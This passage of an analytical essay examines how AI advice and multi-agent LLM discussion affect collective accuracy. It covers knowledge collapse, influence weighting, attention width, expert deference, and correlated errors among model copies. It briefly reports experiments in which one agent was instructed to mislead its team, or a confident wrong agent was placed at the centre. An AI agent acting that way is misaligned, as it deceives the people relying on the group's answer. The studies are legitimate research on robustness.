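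The model also keeps the ties between people and everyone's reliance on the AI fixed. In practice, people may stop asking colleagues once they can ask an AI, or stop asking the AI after it gives them bad advice. The scatter-plot experiments suggest that such changes could improve accuracy if people quickly saw who had been right. Acemoglu and colleagues leave these changes to future work, so their theorem does not show how an AI would affect a network whose ties change.

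### When people stop finding things out

In the aggregator model, the information exists but gets the wrong weights. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different danger: people who receive good advice make less effort to learn, so there is less information to combine.

A decision in their model requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor benefits from understanding the patient, but the general lesson mostly benefits others. An AI that gives good advice about individual patients gives doctors less reason to study cases themselves, so the profession loses the general lessons that study would have produced.

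General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision (the inverse of the error variance), then

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + new knowledge from effort) + Σ²

where Σ² is the amount by which the world changes between periods. Suppose X is 2, Σ² is 0.25 and people's effort adds 2 in each period. New learning then exactly replaces what goes out of date, and X stays at 2. If AI advice leads people to make half the effort, X falls to 1.71, then to 1.62, and eventually settles at 1.56.

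In the full model, the decline continues because general knowledge makes studying a case worthwhile, so people make even less effort as it falls. The outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its payoff. If a 1 per cent fall in the payoff from extra effort reduces effort by less than 4 per cent, general knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. If the response is stronger, general knowledge can fall to zero. A society that starts with enough general knowledge may avoid this collapse, but once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, collapse follows from any starting point.

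More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. Welfare rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls. In very large knowledge-sharing communities where collapse is possible, the most beneficial level of accuracy (measured as precision) is more than 80 per cent of the level that causes collapse. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider deliberately making the advice less precise to keep people learning, but this would be hard to defend to a patient whose doctor could have had better advice today.

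The two models imply different remedies. Better training weights would correct the balance of influence in the aggregator model but would not give anyone a reason to study. Sharing human knowledge more widely always helps in the collapse model, but learning from everyone can do harm in the aggregator model. The collapse model rules out this harm by assuming that a community combines its members' new knowledge correctly.

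The baseline collapse model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is questionable in fields such as protein design, where, as Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar point out, AI has already helped scientists make discoveries. They therefore extend the model to include knowledge that AI generates. As long as it does not fully replace human learning, the qualitative results are the same, except that some knowledge survives a collapse.

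As evidence that AI can displace shared learning, they cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This fits the first step of the argument. But fewer questions do not necessarily mean less new knowledge, because people may mainly have stopped asking questions that others had already answered. These studies also do not measure whether effort responds strongly enough to cause a collapse.

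### AI answers in human groups

When everyone in a group sees the same AI answer, agreement can rise whether or not accuracy does. Suppose the truth is 100, three people answer 70, 90 and 110, and each moves halfway towards the AI's answer. The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 40 to 20 whatever the AI's answer is, but the group's average moves from 90 to 95 if the AI answers 100, and to 75 if it answers 60.

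| | Final answers | Mean | Range | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 70, 90, 110 | 90 | 40 | 16.7 |
| The AI says 95 | 82.5, 92.5, 102.5 | 92.5 | 20 | 9.2 |
| The AI says 70 | 70, 80, 90 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

The range halves in both cases, so someone who measured only agreement could not tell the good advice from the bad.

AI advice can harm a large crowd's accuracy more than a small one's, because the AI's error enters everyone's answer and does not average out. In Galton's competition, the mean guess was exactly right. An AI whose guess was 10 pounds too high would have beaten most of the entrants. If they had all moved halfway towards its guess, most would have become more accurate, but the mean would have been 5 pounds too high. Collecting human and AI answers separately and then combining them avoids this problem. *Beyond AI advice*, a 2026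 paper, reports that this method makes humans and AI together more accurate.

Experiments on AI in human networks have often measured coordination or cooperation rather than accuracy. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on groups that include both people and AI, and describes two such experiments. In a 2017 experiment by Shirado and Christakis, bots placed in a human network helped people coordinate. In another, by McKee and colleagues (2023), an AI planner changed people's ties to increase cooperation. Both experiments aimed to help people act together, so the results do not show whether a similar bot or planner would make beliefs more accurate. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite studies in which writing with ChatGPT made people's texts more alike and changed their opinions, but people could become more similar without becoming better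 informed.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures the accuracy of people who saw predictions from three or five AIs in tasks about income, reoffending and dating. With three AIs, people's accuracy generally improved whether or not the AIs agreed, except on income predictions where all three agreed, probably because people were already accurate on those. With five AIs, accuracy rose in every task when one AI disagreed with the other four, but did not change significantly in any task when the AIs were almost evenly split. When all five agreed, they were usually right, and people did well by following them.

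Agreement among the AIs was therefore a useful sign in these tasks. But the results concern only the accuracy of individual decisions. If thousands of people consulted the same panel, they would also share its mistakes. An experiment would have to measure the group's combined answer to find out whether these shared mistakes outweighed the individual gains.

### Influence and competence among AI agents

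Researchers can directly set how much influence each AI agent has in a group, which is difficult with people. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) built groups of four agents from four families of openly available models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi. Each agent answered alone and then exchanged answers with the others for three rounds. The researchers had tested every agent's competence beforehand, so they could give the most influence to the best agents or to the worst.

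| Change in group accuracy after interaction (percentage points) | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | GPQA (expert questions) | TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | ALFWorld (interactive tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed agents, equal influence | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| More influence for competent agents | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +3.9 |
| Influence unrelated to competence | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
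| More influence for less competent agents | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

The most influential agent had 68 per cent of the influence in groups that favoured competent agents and 74 per cent in groups that favoured less competent ones, so centralization alone cannot explain why the results were nearly opposite. The results differed because different agents held that influence. In human networks, too, the effect of centralization depended on who was central.

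Das and Roy also presented the same evidence as coming from sources of different status. Agents usually accepted strong, correct evidence whatever its source, but gave weak or incorrect evidence much more weight when it came from a high-status agent. A rule that limited changes of mind when the evidence did not support the influential source removed most of the harm. With that rule, discussion changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.0 points across the five tasks, and made little difference on most of them.

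The reported margins of error look too small. For the least favourable arrangement on GPQA, the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.0 to −0.6 points, but the main version of that test has only 448 questions, so one question is worth 0.2 points. The larger effects are more convincing than the small ones. The experiment shows what happens once competent agents have influence, but not whether agents could find out for themselves who is competent.

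AI agents that choose their own contacts may prefer agents that agree with them. Das and Roy describe a 2026 study by Hashemi and Macy that found homophily (a tendency to connect with similar others), social influence and polarization in 7 million posts and interactions among about 32,000 AI agents on a social platform. If agents do prefer agreement, those with popular opinions may gain influence, as can happen among people.

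### How widely agents listen

An agent may have access to messages from hundreds of others but take in only a few. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, model this by giving each source a score s, which combines how much the agent hears from the source with the source's standing in the network. Then

share of attention for source j = sⱼ^(1/w) / (the sum of s^(1/w) over all sources)

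where w is the width of attention. Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a width of 1, their shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. At a width of 0.3, they are 81, 15 and 4 per cent, and at much larger widths they become nearly equal.

If attention is narrow and everyone's leading source is the same agent, the effective crowd size stays at eight or below, however many agents join. With very wide attention, it approaches

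(the sum of everyone's number of ties)² / (the sum of the squared numbers of ties)

provided that all ties run both ways. This equals the number of agents only if they all have equally many ties. In a star of 1,000 agents where everyone also counts themselves as a tie, it is only about 9, so listening widely cannot make up for a very uneven network.

Liu and colleagues tested the model mainly with copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one task, each of 24 agents held a different clue, and a confident agent with the wrong answer sat at the centre. Widening attention raised group accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, a game in which 16 agents try to identify a hidden enemy, the gain was 61 points, again with the misleading agent at the centre. When the researchers removed the misleading source, narrow attention no longer caused a collapse.

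These gains are large partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers' software set the width of attention by choosing whose messages each agent saw, and on a narrow setting it mostly showed them messages from the agent that was wrong. So the experiment shows the danger of filtering messages by prominence, but it doesn't measure how widely language models attend when they can see every message.

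To remedy this, Liu and colleagues reduce the weight of any source that receives more than its share of attention. With narrow attention, this raised accuracy from 10 to 61 per cent in the task with clues, but only from 5 to 18 per cent in Werewolf, which had fewer rounds. The adjustment pushes all agents towards equal influence, which is ideal only if they are equally reliable. In a group like those of Das and Roy, it would also reduce the influence of the most competent agents. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests that equal influence is not always best. In networks of stronger and weaker agents coordinating their choices of colour, placing the stronger ones at the centre led to 1.5 fewer conflicts among 8 agents and 10.6 fewer among 50.

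### Teams that compromise with their best member

Even a team that knows who its expert is may not follow that expert's advice. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one task, the teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire. One agent received the information behind the official expert ranking. The teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two, both small models by current standards.

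The teams' errors were 56 per cent larger than the expert's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 59 per cent larger when everyone did. In a similar task about survival on the Moon, the figures were 79 and 82 per cent. The teams therefore had less trouble identifying the expert than using what the expert knew. Teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two to eight members.

Transcripts suggest that compromise was the reason. In two of the three discussion tasks, teams did worse when members proposed a middle position between the expert's ranking and their own, and better when they deferred to the expert. If the expert correctly ranks an item 15th and another agent ranks it 5th, a compromise at 10th is wrong by five places. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage. When one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to mislead the others, the teams'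 results hardly suffered.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different, mostly newer models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Some of these teams included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

| Correct answers (%) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
| Team, expert not named | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
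| Team, expert named for each question | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
| At least one member right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79 |

Teams that did not know who the expert was fell short by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, though the paper's headline claim is that teams fell short by this much even when they knew. The shortfall is measured against the last row, where the "expert" is whichever member happened to be right. No real team could reliably reach that standard. If four agents guess at random between four options, at least one of them will be right 68 per cent of the time.

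The teams without a named expert scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five benchmarks and clearly worse on the fifth, MATH-500. Teams that knew the expert for each question beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but the researchers could name that expert only because they had the correct answers. So the survival tasks are good evidence that agents compromise too much with a known expert, while the benchmarks mainly show that a team uses more computation than its best member and seldom does better.

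Discussion can still improve AI agents' estimates. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated the number of plastic discs in a jar from photographs, first alone, then together, then alone again. The average squared error of their individual estimates fell from 0.230 to 0.159. Averaging 12 estimates that groups had agreed on was also much more accurate than averaging 36 separate ones, much as Navajas and colleagues had found with people. By contrast, Pappu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which majority voting accounted for nearly all the benefit of debate followed by a vote. The tasks may explain the difference. A majority vote can correct scattered mistakes without discussion, but if most models undercount the discs, they need a better way of counting.

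### Why copies of one model are not independent voices

A thousand copies of a model do not provide a thousand independent opinions, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. When copies receive the same question and information, their answers differ only because the model chooses its words with some randomness. With that randomness switched off, as in most of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, they normally give the same answer.

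Suppose the truth is 100 and a model's answers average 120 with a standard deviation of 10. A single answer has an expected squared error of 500, of which 400 comes from the model's tendency to answer too high and 100 from randomness. Averaging the answers of 100 copies of the model reduces the random part to 1 but leaves the 400. Adding a different model whose answers average 90, with equal weight, would bring the combined average to about 105 and the squared error to about 25.

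Copies of a model share its tendencies, so their errors are correlated across questions. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, ten copies are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1.25. A unanimous vote among them is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, and mostly confirms that the model tends to give it.

Copies of an AI model are more useful when they have different information or do different work. In the experiment with 24 clues, the agents shared one model, but each held information that the others lacked, so listening to all of them was worthwhile. Copies can also search different documents or try different solutions. Giving them different job titles or personalities adds no information by itself, and the group still lacks whatever the model never learned.

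Using different models reduces the problem but may not solve it, because companies train their models on overlapping material. Douven cites a study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. This shows that a small set of models can do well, but the study used only 31 questions and could easily have missed a real difference.

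Past scores can also mislead a designer who wants to give the best model the most influence. Douven found that large commercial models seemed to beat smaller ones by 35.8 per cent on forecasting questions. On questions whose answers became known only after all the models had been trained, the advantage shrank to 8.9 per cent and the ranking of individual models changed. Some models' training data probably included answers to the older questions, so part of their apparent forecasting skill was memory.
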